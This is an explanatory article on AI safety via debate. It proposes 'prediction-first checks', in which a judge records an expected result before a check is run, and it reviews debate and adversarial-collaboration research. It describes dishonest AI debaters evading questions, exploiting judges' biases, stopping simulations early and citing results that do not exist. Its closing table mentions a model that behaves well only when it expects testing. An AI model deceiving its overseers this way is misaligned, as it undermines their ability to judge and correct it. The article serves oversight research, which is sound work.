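# AI debate protocols in which the judge predicts the result of a check before seeing it

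## Why would a debater ask the judge to predict a result before showing it?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with both human and AI debaters and judges.

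A prediction-first check is a suggested addition to such a debate. One debater names a step whose result is easy to establish, for example by running a short program or looking up a quotation. The judge writes down the result they expect before seeing the actual one. In debate, a judge can reject a true answer just because it sounds wrong, and the check is meant to address this weakness.

### The debate and what it is for

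In the original version of debate, both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler can't check every destination for every possible problem, but doesn't much need to if each debater has a reason to look for the worst problem with the other's answer.

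Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Their debaters may choose any answer, even the same one, but experimenters usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest debater to defend a wrong one.

The judge's verdict can serve as a training reward, which was its original purpose, or as a decision. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript shows little, since the losing side may just have argued badly. The hope is that a model with enough practice at winning debates will learn to give correct answers. People needn't judge every round, because a second model can learn to imitate their verdicts. After training, the model can answer questions without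 a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is a recent example of debate in training. Under the rules in one of its judge prompts, for mathematics questions, no one can run code, search or use a calculator, which would exclude most of the checks discussed here.

When the verdict is a decision, its purpose is to settle the case at hand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, two AI debaters argued over whether a factual claim was true, and a person then ruled on it. A wrong ruling there is one mistake, but rewarding a wrong answer is worse because it teaches the model to produce more answers like it.

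Researchers usually test whether the second debater adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system (or person) argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

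Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they hadn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants. When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, accuracy didn't differ between debate and consultancy. According to the review of earlier work in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agree more with stronger consultants and so make more mistakes. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow just because the consultant has become better at misleading people.

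### When the truth sounds wrong

Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits what they already believe instead of by whether its logic holds. The judge may also think the premises Bob needs are false, even if both debaters know they are true. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the method, states the same worry more bluntly, saying that human judges might just believe whatever they want to believe.

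When the truth is counterintuitive, the honest debater has to persuade the judge to give up an intuition and then offer something to replace it, while the dishonest debater can agree with the judge and add a few plausible-sounding reasons. It may still be possible in principle to refute the lie, but doing so within a few hundred words can be much harder than telling it.

A small experiment in the original paper shows a version of this with no human involved. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Each debater declared a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake. The classifier got 59.4% of digits right from random pixels and 88.9% when debaters chose them. Some lies succeeded more often than others, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened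 because debaters could reveal only nonblack pixels, so an honest debater couldn't rule out an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has white. The dishonest debater could therefore win using only real pixels, when the judge's expectations were wrong and the rules kept the honest debater from correcting them.

Asking the judge again wouldn't have fixed that error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human answers, which enough repeated sampling can overcome, from systematic error. People who share a wrong intuition about physics will mostly give the same wrong verdict, so asking more of them doesn't help.

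Judges do sometimes change their minds for the better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetoric aimed at judges' biases moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used it.

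### The ice cube and the slinky

OpenAI tested debates about counterintuitive questions in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* (2020) that if you hire a physicist and pay for answers by how good they look to a layperson, you will get lazy and incorrect physics. To look for a better arrangement, they had people play the AI systems. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts and very little mathematics.

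One of their favorites is about an ice cube that has a large air bubble inside and floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same?

The water level stays the same when the ice melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so a 100-gram ice cube takes up 100 cubic centimeters below the waterline. Once melted, it is 100 grams of water, which also fills 100 cubic centimeters. The bubble makes the cube bulkier and lets it float higher, but the air weighs almost nothing, so neither volume changes.

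The explanation is short, but a reader may still feel that the air must have been taking up room. A dishonest debater used that feeling in a related debate about an iceberg with an air bubble floating in a tub, arguing that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The argument relies on two meanings of "iceberg". The remaining ice does displace more water after the air has gone, but the ice and air together do not. When the honest debater attacked the argument under one meaning, the dishonest debater could switch to the other. Barnes and colleagues found no reliable way for the honest debater to expose this within the small amount of text the judge could take in.

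The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, so that anyone could see honesty's advantage. In the first debates, the two sides exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, so the team brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to stall.

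This work was mostly in-house trial and error, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it. It is decent evidence that capable judges can get lost in a free-text debate, though it doesn't reliably show how often that happens. Barnes and colleagues also attributed the failures more to evasion and ambiguity than to the judges' intuitions, so the work doesn't show how much harm the intuitions did. Their later fixes, such as narrowing the debate to a single disputed claim and cross-examining a debater's earlier self, deal with evasion but still leave the judge with only the arguments to go on.

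Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid certain questions, including one about the counterintuitive behavior of slinkies, the toy springs. Definitive video of the behavior exists, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of it. Barnes and colleagues wanted debaters to win by understanding the problem, and they did not expect or require debate to work for someone whose whole case is "I don't know why, but I have the evidence". That was a sensible choice for a study of reasoning, but it excluded the kind of question where the honest debater's best move is to have the judge write down a prediction and then watch the video.

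They met the reverse problem too. Barnes, playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes, was confident that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. A dishonest argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, pointed the other way, and Barnes couldn't find the flaw in it. A frictionless simulation might have counted against that argument without anyone locating the mistake. (A real pair of pipes has friction, so a kitchen experiment could have misled everybody.)

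### The proposed remedy

In a prediction-first check on the ice cube, the honest debater might start by naming a check, meaning a step that someone can settle with little effort during the debate by a means neither debater controls. Here the check is to fill a glass to the brim, lower the cube in, and catch and weigh the overflow. The judge records a prediction of whether the overflow will weigh more than the cube, less, or the same. The executor, a trusted person or program that carries out the check, then reports the weights, and they match. A judge who thought the bubble would push extra water aside now has a wrong prediction on record. The honest debater then adds a linking claim, which connects the result to the question under debate. In this case, the claim is that the melted cube will weigh as much as the overflow did, so it will exactly fill the space the floating cube took up.

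One could also settle the question by letting the ice cube melt and looking at the glass. When a direct test like that is available, nobody needs a debate. Prediction-first checks are of interest for questions too large to test directly, where an easily obtained result bears on one disputed step and the debaters have to argue the rest.

Three separate benefits might follow, and a debate could have one without the others.

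The most obvious reason is that the check supplies evidence. The weights are worth knowing whether or not the judge predicts them. Research on multi-agent debate, where AI agents work together on a task, gives this some support. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compares 19 published results and finds that such debate tends to help, often by 8 to 16 percentage points, where the critic can test an answer objectively by calculation or by running code. Where checking takes subjective judgment, the effects are mixed or negative. Those agents weren't trying to fool a judge, though. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small experiment with a dishonest debater, in which the judge could ask a truthful source a limited number of yes-or-no questions about an invented world. On average, the judges did worse with this access than without it, so a few verified facts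 apparently don't guarantee a better verdict.

Predicting the result could also make the judge notice that their intuition was wrong, but this is a psychological claim and needs psychological evidence. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from predicting, because by Bayes' rule what they should believe after seeing a result depends on what they believed before and how probable the result was under each answer, and writing down a guess changes neither. Real judges may skim past a result, explain it away, or decide that they expected it all along. Liu and colleagues note that even trained judges show this last habit, called hindsight bias. A judge who has committed to "more" and then sees "the same" has a harder time doing any of this, and might trust their intuition about floating ice a little less when the next claim arrives. Classroom research on prediction is relevant to whether people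 react this way, but the learners in it don't have a skilled opponent offering them ways to explain the result away.

Finally, the record of predictions lets other people audit the judge. Suppose a judge confidently mispredicts three checks about buoyancy and then rules on a buoyancy question. Whoever runs the training could give that verdict less weight or send the question to someone else. This would be useful even if the judge learned nothing from the surprises. The prediction has to come before the result, because an account given afterwards of what the judge would have predicted may already contain the answer. Irving and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2018, to ask for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate to see whether it was converging.

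Researchers have studied these parts separately, and no published experiment appears to have tested them together. The closest is probably the reading-comprehension study by Michael and colleagues. Its debaters could show the judge quotations that the software certified as verbatim, which count as checks here. Its judges recorded the probability that an answer was correct, before the first speech and again on every turn, but they did not have to predict what a passage would contain before seeing it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, also does not include the idea among the eight open problems it lists under systematic human error.

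## How would one round of such a debate run?

The full sequence is still an untested proposal, but scientists who disagree with one another have used most of its steps. Their experience suggests what goes wrong when a step is missing.

The Monty Hall problem is a convenient example because the answer is certain, yet most people don't believe it. In Utah State University's wording, a game show contestant chooses one of three doors. There is a car behind one door and a goat behind each of the others. The host, who knows what is behind every door, opens one of the unchosen doors and reveals a goat. The contestant may then keep the first door or switch to the other closed one.

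Switching doors wins the car two thirds of the time, although it seems to make no difference because two doors remain and the car could be behind either. The first choice is right one time in three, and in those games switching loses. In the other games the first door hides a goat, so the host has to reveal the second goat and the car must be behind the remaining door. The columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine. *Monty Hall and the ‘Leibniz Illusion’*, an article in the magazine *Chance*, describes the more than 10,000 letters she received, most of them from readers, many with PhDs, who were absolutely sure she was wrong.

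Suppose the honest debater argues that switching wins two thirds of the time, and the dishonest debater argues that it wins half the time. The judge thinks the answer is obviously half.

### The steps

1. A debater names a check and its possible results. Here the honest debater proposes that a program play the game 100 times, switch every time and count the wins, so the result will be a number from 0 to 100.
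2. Both debaters state the linking claim and record their own predictions. They agree that the program's share of wins estimates the chance of winning by switching. The honest debater predicts about 67 wins, the dishonest debater about 50.
3. The opponent may object to the wording. The dishonest debater asks how the simulated host picks a door, and the honest debater adds the rule to the description.
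4. The judge records a prediction, which is 50.
5. The executor runs the program.
6. The executor shows everyone the result, 67 wins.
7. Each debater interprets the result in a few sentences.
8. The judge revises the verdict or keeps it.

### Agreeing on what a result would mean

If nobody says beforehand what the results would mean, a clever debater can explain any of them away. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a disagreement with his wife, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same.

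Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before seeing the result, people reason forward from their theory, and the extra assumption that would rescue it is hard to find. Afterwards they can find it much more easily by working backwards from the result. Kahneman and Treisman were arguing in good faith, and a dishonest debater would presumably be worse. Writing down the linking claim makes such rescues visible, though it doesn't prevent them. If the dishonest debater says after seeing 67 that simulations are a poor guide to game shows, the judge can ask why it agreed to the claim earlier.

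The debaters' predictions show whether the check is diagnostic, meaning that its result is much more likely if one debater is right than if the other is. Counting how often the host reveals a goat would be useless, because both debaters would predict 100 times out of 100. A dishonest debater could try to avoid being contradicted by the result by also predicting 67 wins, but anyone who accepts the linking claim and predicts 67 has more or less conceded the question.

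The objection to the wording protects against a check that tests something other than the claim in dispute. Suppose the simulated host opens one of the two unchosen doors at random, and the program discards every game in which the car appears. Switching then wins only half of the remaining games. A judge could easily miss the difference between this program and the right one, and its result would confirm the judge's intuition.

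In the experiment with invented worlds in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, one judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't say whether there was a dispute. The truthful source answered no, so a claim that was basically right looked false. With the larger of two judge models, roughly 60% of the verdicts that went from right to wrong involved a similar misleading denial. An opponent allowed to object might have caught some of these denials.

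But a debater with unlimited objections could block every check. Even people who want a test can struggle to agree on one. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers with rival views on whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and only one was acceptable to all of them. A debate would probably need to limit each side to one or two objections and let a neutral party settle the check's wording.

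### Why 100 games and not 20?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one answer over the other. It is the probability of the result if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In the Monty Hall check, each win multiplies the ratio for the honest debater's answer by 4/3 (2/3 divided by 1/2), and each loss multiplies it by 2/3 (1/3 divided by 1/2).

With 13 wins in 20 games, the ratio is (4/3)¹³ × (2/3)⁷, or about 2.5. With 67 wins in 100, it is (4/3)⁶⁷ × (2/3)³³, or about 360. The share of wins is nearly the same, but the second result is much stronger evidence. A judge who gave the honest answer a 10% chance should raise that to about 21% given the first result alone, or to about 98% given the second alone.

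Twenty games can also favor the dishonest debater by chance. Switching wins two thirds of the time, but almost one run of 20 in five will produce 11 wins or fewer, which is evidence for the dishonest debater's answer of one half. With 100 games, the debaters can agree beforehand that 62 wins or more count for two thirds, 55 or fewer count for half, and anything between counts for neither. Any result that counts for one answer is then at least 11 times as likely if that answer is right as if the other is.

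The debaters have to fix the number of games before the run, because otherwise one of them could stop it when the tally happened to suit them. Even if switching wins two thirds of the time, there is an even chance that losses will outnumber wins at some point in an indefinite run, usually early on. A dishonest debater could halt the program there and present a real tally in which switching won less than half the games. A judge who looked only at the percentage, without working out the likelihood ratio, might not see that a single opening loss favors "half" over "two thirds" by only 1.5 to 1.

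Theoretical work on debate also fixes the sample size in advance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for computations that involve chance. At each step one debater states the probability of the next outcome, and the opponent can stop the debate if it thinks the first debater has broken the rules. The verifier then draws a preset number of samples and rules against the first debater if their average is too far from the stated probability. The number of samples depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. With that sensitivity set at 1, the protocol requires about 20 million samples, enough to catch discrepancies of about 1 in 600. The protocol is a precedent for fixing the sample size but not for asking the judge to predict, because a debater makes the prediction and the verifier only checks it.

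### The judge's prediction and the executor's run

The judge predicts before the run to guard against hindsight bias. The prediction might be one number or a set of probabilities. It is less clear whether the judge should see the debaters' predictions first. A judge who sees "67" and "50" may pick the number given by the debater they already believe. Hiding the numbers records the judge's own intuition more cleanly, though the judge still has to know the linking claim to understand how the result bears on the debate.

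The executor has to be independent of both debaters, since a debater who reports its own check can invent a result. The judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a warning that a debater might cite results that don't exist. Bowes and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving all the analysis to a moderator who had not led work for any of the rival views and had no part in designing the study.

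A popular story about the Monty Hall problem suggests that running the check can convince someone when argument fails. In the version on the Utah State University page, the mathematician Paul Erdős rejected vos Savant's proof and changed his mind only after seeing a computer simulation. The first-hand source is a column by Andrew Vazsonyi, a mathematician whom Erdős visited in 1995. Vazsonyi (1999) writes in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist* that Erdős heard the answer and replied, "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference."

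Vazsonyi showed Erdős a decision tree, a diagram of every choice and its outcome, but it didn't help. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and demanded a reason. Vazsonyi had no common-sense explanation, so he ran a simulation 100,000 times, and switching won about two thirds of the games. Erdős was "reluctantly convinced" but complained that he still didn't understand why. A few days later, after the mathematician Ron Graham explained it to him, he said he understood. Vazsonyi's other account, *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes’ Theorem*, gives the same order of events.

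The story is roughly right, but it depends on one witness, and in that account Erdős was resisting Vazsonyi's decision tree, not vos Savant. Erdős also committed to an answer aloud before the simulation, so the episode was an accidental prediction-first check, though nobody can tell whether the commitment made any difference. The popular version leaves out that Erdős accepted the correct answer before he understood it. Acceptance is enough for a judge who only has to rule on this question, but it would be little help if the next question were about a host who opens doors at random.

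### Interpreting the result

The debaters need a chance to speak after the result because the check may have gone wrong. The program could contain a bug, or the result could fall in the range that favors neither side. They should keep it short, because this is when people become better at explaining away a result they didn't expect, which Kahneman described as gaining 15 IQ points. The judge needs to give a verdict both before and after the check, or nobody can tell what the check changed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before the debate and again at the end, when they also wrote a justification. A prediction-first check would also record the judge's verdict and confidence before and after a single result.

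Results can be hard to interpret even after careful preparation, as a large study of consciousness by the Cogitate consortium shows. The consortium tested two theories through adversarial collaboration, a method in which rival researchers design an experiment together and record their opposing predictions before running it. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the brain, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex at the front. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and it is located mainly towards the back of the brain.

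The plan for the study, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), sorted the possible outcomes in advance, with a separate category for negative results that might only reflect the limits of the methods. Teams with no stake in either theory then collected and analyzed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people who looked at images while the researchers measured their brain activity.

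Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, which the researchers generally didn't find. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization at the back of the brain, which they didn't find either. The neutral researchers described these failed predictions, the proponents of each theory added their own interpretations, and the paper did not name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the same data.

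The weak point was the linking claim. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* describes all three tested predictions as quite peripheral to the theories, because they were about brain activity and not the theories' central ideas. Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged that a theorist could respond to a failed prediction by revising the brain regions involved and keeping the core of the theory. The Monty Hall check doesn't have this problem, because the simulated game is the game in the question. Most debates worth having will fall between these two cases, and the judge will need to hear how much of the answer depends on the result.

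The losing side is unlikely to concede. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. They rarely abandoned their original theories, though many developed a more nuanced view. This matters less in debate, where only the judge has to be persuaded. The collaborations also took more effort at the start than ordinary ones, and the study probably understates their difficulty because its sample left out anyone who had given up partway through.

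### Who should name the check?

In a famous case from physics, the opponent named the check. Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to the French Academy of Sciences in 1818. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. By the usual account, Poisson thought this was absurd and therefore refuted the theory. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment with a small metal disc and saw the spot. It appears because light waves passing the edge of a disc all travel the same distance to the center of its shadow, so they arrive in step and reinforce one another.

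Poisson had supplied the linking claim himself, so he had little reason to complain that the test misrepresented Fresnel's theory. Even so, the spot didn't confirm everything Fresnel believed. Leconte explains in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism* that Fresnel's own derivation of the spot referred to moving particles of ether, a substance that physicists later abandoned. The prediction also works without the ether. Leconte cites the philosopher of science John Worrall, who suggests that the spot carried little weight with scientists at the time, and *State of the field* lists it among the cases that scholars still dispute. So although the story is a good model of a prediction-first check, it is poor evidence that such checks change minds.

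Poisson expected to win, but a dishonest debater who knows that switching wins two thirds of the time has no reason to propose the simulation. The honest debater will therefore usually have to propose it. The rules could instead require each side to name a check on which the two predictions differ. A debater who couldn't find one would at least look evasive.

Letting the judge choose which assertions to check gives neither debater control over the choice, but judges may choose badly. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge decided which assertions to put to the truthful source. With the larger judge model, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge could ask no questions, 8.8% with one question, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. It won none of 39 debates when the judge had 20 questions. With the smaller judge model, the dishonest debater won more often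 at every question limit, and its win rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two. The smaller model often asked about something the dishonest debater had said that was true but irrelevant, and took the confirmation as support for the whole argument. Stating the linking claim first ought to reduce this error, but nobody has tested this.

Software could also make the choice. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents represent rival theories of how people sort things into categories. The agents propose experiments, and the system picks the one that should reveal most about which theory is right. It registers the predictions, obtains the result and updates the probability of each theory. The agents then interpret the result and criticize one another.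 This is probably the closest AI precedent for the order of steps in a prediction-first check.

In simulations where one of three theories had generated the data, the system always identified that theory when the data had no noise. For one of the theories, it failed when more than 10% of the simulated responses were random. A formula updates the probabilities, with no judge whose intuition might interfere, so the results are evidence about choosing informative experiments and not about persuading anyone.

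### Declining, sealing and repeating checks

A judge with limited time might want the right to decline a check. But judges will be most tempted to decline when they feel sure of the result, which is when a wrong intuition does the most damage. For example, someone convinced that switching makes no difference sees little point in watching a program confirm it. One compromise is to let the judge decline only when both debaters predict the same result.

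The executor could also run the check before the judge predicts, keep the result sealed, and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The file would also need some random characters, because a count from 0 to 100 is easy to guess. Sealing the result stops anyone from rerunning the simulation after seeing the judge's prediction and keeping the more convenient answer. However, the run costs money even if the judge then declines, and someone might leak the result. For a program that involves chance, it may be enough to fix in advance the starting number that determines its random choices, so that every rerun gives the same count.

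A single check can mislead even when everyone has prepared it fairly. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) studied a common mistake in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* After reading a description of a woman named Linda, people tend to estimate that, out of 100 people, more are "bank tellers and are feminists" than are bank tellers, which is impossible. Hertwig had blamed the ambiguity of "and", and expected the clearer phrase "and are" to remove the mistake. Kahneman expected the mistake to persist.

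The mistake persisted in the first experiment, with average estimates of 40 for the combined group and 25 for bank tellers. Hertwig then proposed removing an unrelated category that participants had also been estimating, and the estimates became nearly equal, at 22 and 21. Kahneman proposed adding several unrelated categories, and the mistake came back. Declaring a winner after the first experiment would have been wrong, because the result depended on which unrelated categories participants estimated, and neither man had thought that important.

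They had agreed beforehand that each side could add one study after the first. Kahneman considered this the key part of their rules because it let the loser put hindsight to use. A debate could copy the rule by giving each debater one follow-up check, with the judge making a new prediction each time. In the Monty Hall debate, the dishonest debater might use its follow-up to test the host who opens doors at random. The judge would then see that switching wins half the time with that host and two thirds of the time with a host who knowingly avoids the car, and would better understand why the host's knowledge matters.

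## Which claims can be checked cheaply within one debate?

Few disputes are as easy to check as one about a game show that can be simulated. Suppose a city's buses arrive every ten minutes on average, and passengers complain that their average wait is longer than five minutes. The honest debater argues that the complaint is probably right. The dishonest debater argues that the passengers are exaggerating. The judge may well agree with the dishonest debater, reasoning that someone who arrives at a random moment should, on average, be halfway between two buses and so wait five minutes.

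The complaint can easily be right. If the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes, the average gap is still 10 minutes, but the long gaps take up three quarters of the day. A passenger therefore has a 75% chance of arriving during a long gap, where the average wait is 7.5 minutes, and a 25% chance of arriving during a short gap, where it is 2.5 minutes. The overall average wait is 6.25 minutes.

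The honest debater could propose this calculation, a simulation, a program that works through the bus company's records, or a sentence from the company's annual report as a check. These checks would establish different things, and none would establish everything.

### Five conditions for a usable check

The steps of a round suggest five conditions. They are inferences from the protocol, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

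1. The check costs little compared with the debate. A program can read a day's bus records in seconds, but posting observers at every stop would take weeks.
2. Both debaters accept the executor. A standard program on a neutral computer will usually do, while an expert whom one debater picked will not.
3. The debaters list the possible results, and what each would mean, before anyone sees them.
4. The two positions predict different results. Both debaters expect the average gap to be ten minutes, so measuring the gap would be useless.
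5. The judge can assess the linking claim. Here the judge has to see why the times at which buses arrived determine how long people waited.

The linking claim is probably the hardest to get right. If the judge has to trust one of the debaters about why a result matters, the check hasn't removed the need for trust. The mathematics debates in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* show how this can happen. The judge had to rule on whether the final answer was correct, and flawed working can still end in the right number. A judge could therefore have checked the flawed step quickly and accurately, and might still have had to derive the answer alone to know how to rule.

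### Code, calculations and simulations

Running a program can refute the claim that it always works, since one wrong output is enough, but it can't prove the claim while other inputs remain untested. A program that computes waiting times might work on every ordinary day and fail on the night the clocks change. The debater who says a program works should therefore let the opponent pick the inputs.

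Running a program correctly may not show whether its answer is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues built some of their debates from school mathematics problems, with two short programs as the competing answers. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The researchers ran the programs when they prepared the questions, to make sure that one gave the right answer and the other a wrong one, but they left code execution within debates to future work. If the judge had been able to run both programs, it would have got two different numbers, and the numbers alone would not have shown which was right. A calculation would show that the answer is five hours, because 8 pages in 20 minutes is 24 pages an hour.

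A calculation is exact, but it depends on its premises. The figure of 6.25 minutes assumes that the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes and that passengers arrive at random. If passengers use an app to reach the stop a minute before the bus, the arithmetic is still correct but no longer describes their wait. A short calculation has few premises, and they are easy to see, so the opponent can challenge each one.

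Simulations can handle situations that are too complicated for a short calculation, such as crowds that delay the buses they board, but more of their assumptions are hidden in the code. For example, the code may assume that buses always have room, so that no passenger has to wait for the next one, and the judge may not notice. When the debaters disagree about an assumption, the executor can run the simulation both ways. If the result barely changes, the debaters can stop arguing about it.

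### What a verified quotation proves

Debate researchers have used quotation checks more than any other kind. A program compares the debater's quotation with the source, which takes very little computation and leaves both sides little to dispute. A match proves that the words occur in the source, but they may not be representative of it. For example, the bus company's report might contain the words "every ten minutes on average", followed by a page about buses arriving in pairs.

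In the reading-comprehension debates by Michael and colleagues, each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and a typical debate between people revealed 3.5% of the text. The researchers left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could have settled them.

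Quoting more text didn't lead to better verdicts. Human consultants revealed 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for two human debaters together, but judges were right less often with consultants. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. The quotations were genuine, but the consultant had left out the passage that mattered. In a debate the opponent can supply that passage, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed.

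Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters a similar tool, which marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and as unverified otherwise. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In a side experiment, GPT-4-Turbo played both the debaters and the judge. The judge did worst when the debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. Arguing apparently helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

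This is encouraging, but the same study also shows the limits of checks. AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, and a check helps only if the judge uses its result. When human judges ruled wrongly after a debate, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of cases. The right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting in 26%, and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%. These figures overlap because one error could have several causes. Better quotations would fix many of these errors, but when the answer is only implicit in the story, the judge still needs a claim that links the quotations to the answer, and no quotation can verify that claim.

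Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of quotation tool on three sets of questions about articles. All but the weakest judge did better with a debate than when answering alone without the article, but reading the article worked best. On questions with no article to quote from, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues noted that verified quotations seemed to matter more than arguments in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. They warned that a quotation tool may be an unrealistic model of supervising superhuman AI, whose advantage over people will probably include reasoning as well as access to documents.

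Newer experiments use a wider range of evidence. Debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had reference sources to cite. In *Debating Truth* (2025), AI agents that debated retrieved evidence assessed factual claims more accurately than agents that worked alone or cooperated. Retrieval can show that a source contains a statement, but the statement may be false. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran debates about code in which a critic could name an input that would make a program fail.

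None of these experiments had the judge predict what a quoted passage would say before reading it. To set up such a check, a debater would have to describe the passage without quoting it, for instance as the sentence where the captain explains why the ship turned back. The judge would predict the explanation and then read the sentence. This wouldn't work for a claim that the captain never explains it, because there would be no passage to quote. The best evidence for that claim is that an opponent with every reason to find such a passage has failed to produce one.

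### How ten claims fare

The table applies the five conditions to ten invented disputes.

| Claim in dispute | Possible check | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers wait longer than half the average gap between buses | Calculate the waits from a day's records | Usable if the judge accepts that passengers arrive at random |
| A sorting program never loses an item | Run it on lists that the opponent picks | Usable. One failure refutes the claim, but successes cover only the lists tried |
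| Closing a certain road would shorten everyone's drive | Simulate the traffic with and without the road | Usable if both debaters accept the traffic model |
| A long report opposes the merger it discusses | Quote its recommendation | Usable if the report makes an explicit recommendation, weak if its opposition is only implied |
| In a group of 30 people, two probably share a birthday | Calculate the probability, which is about 71% | Settles the question |
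| A new proof is valid | Run a proof checker | Settles the question, once everyone agrees that the formal statement is the right one |
| A drug prevents heart attacks over ten years | Run a clinical trial | Fails because it is slow and expensive |
| A country will have fewer people in 2080 than today | Count them in 2080 | Fails because no result can arrive during the debate |
| A museum ought to return a disputed statue | None | Fails because the debaters could agree on every fact and still disagree |
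| An AI model behaves well because it shares its developers' values, and not because it expects to be tested | Test its behavior | Fails because both explanations predict good behavior in any test the model recognizes |

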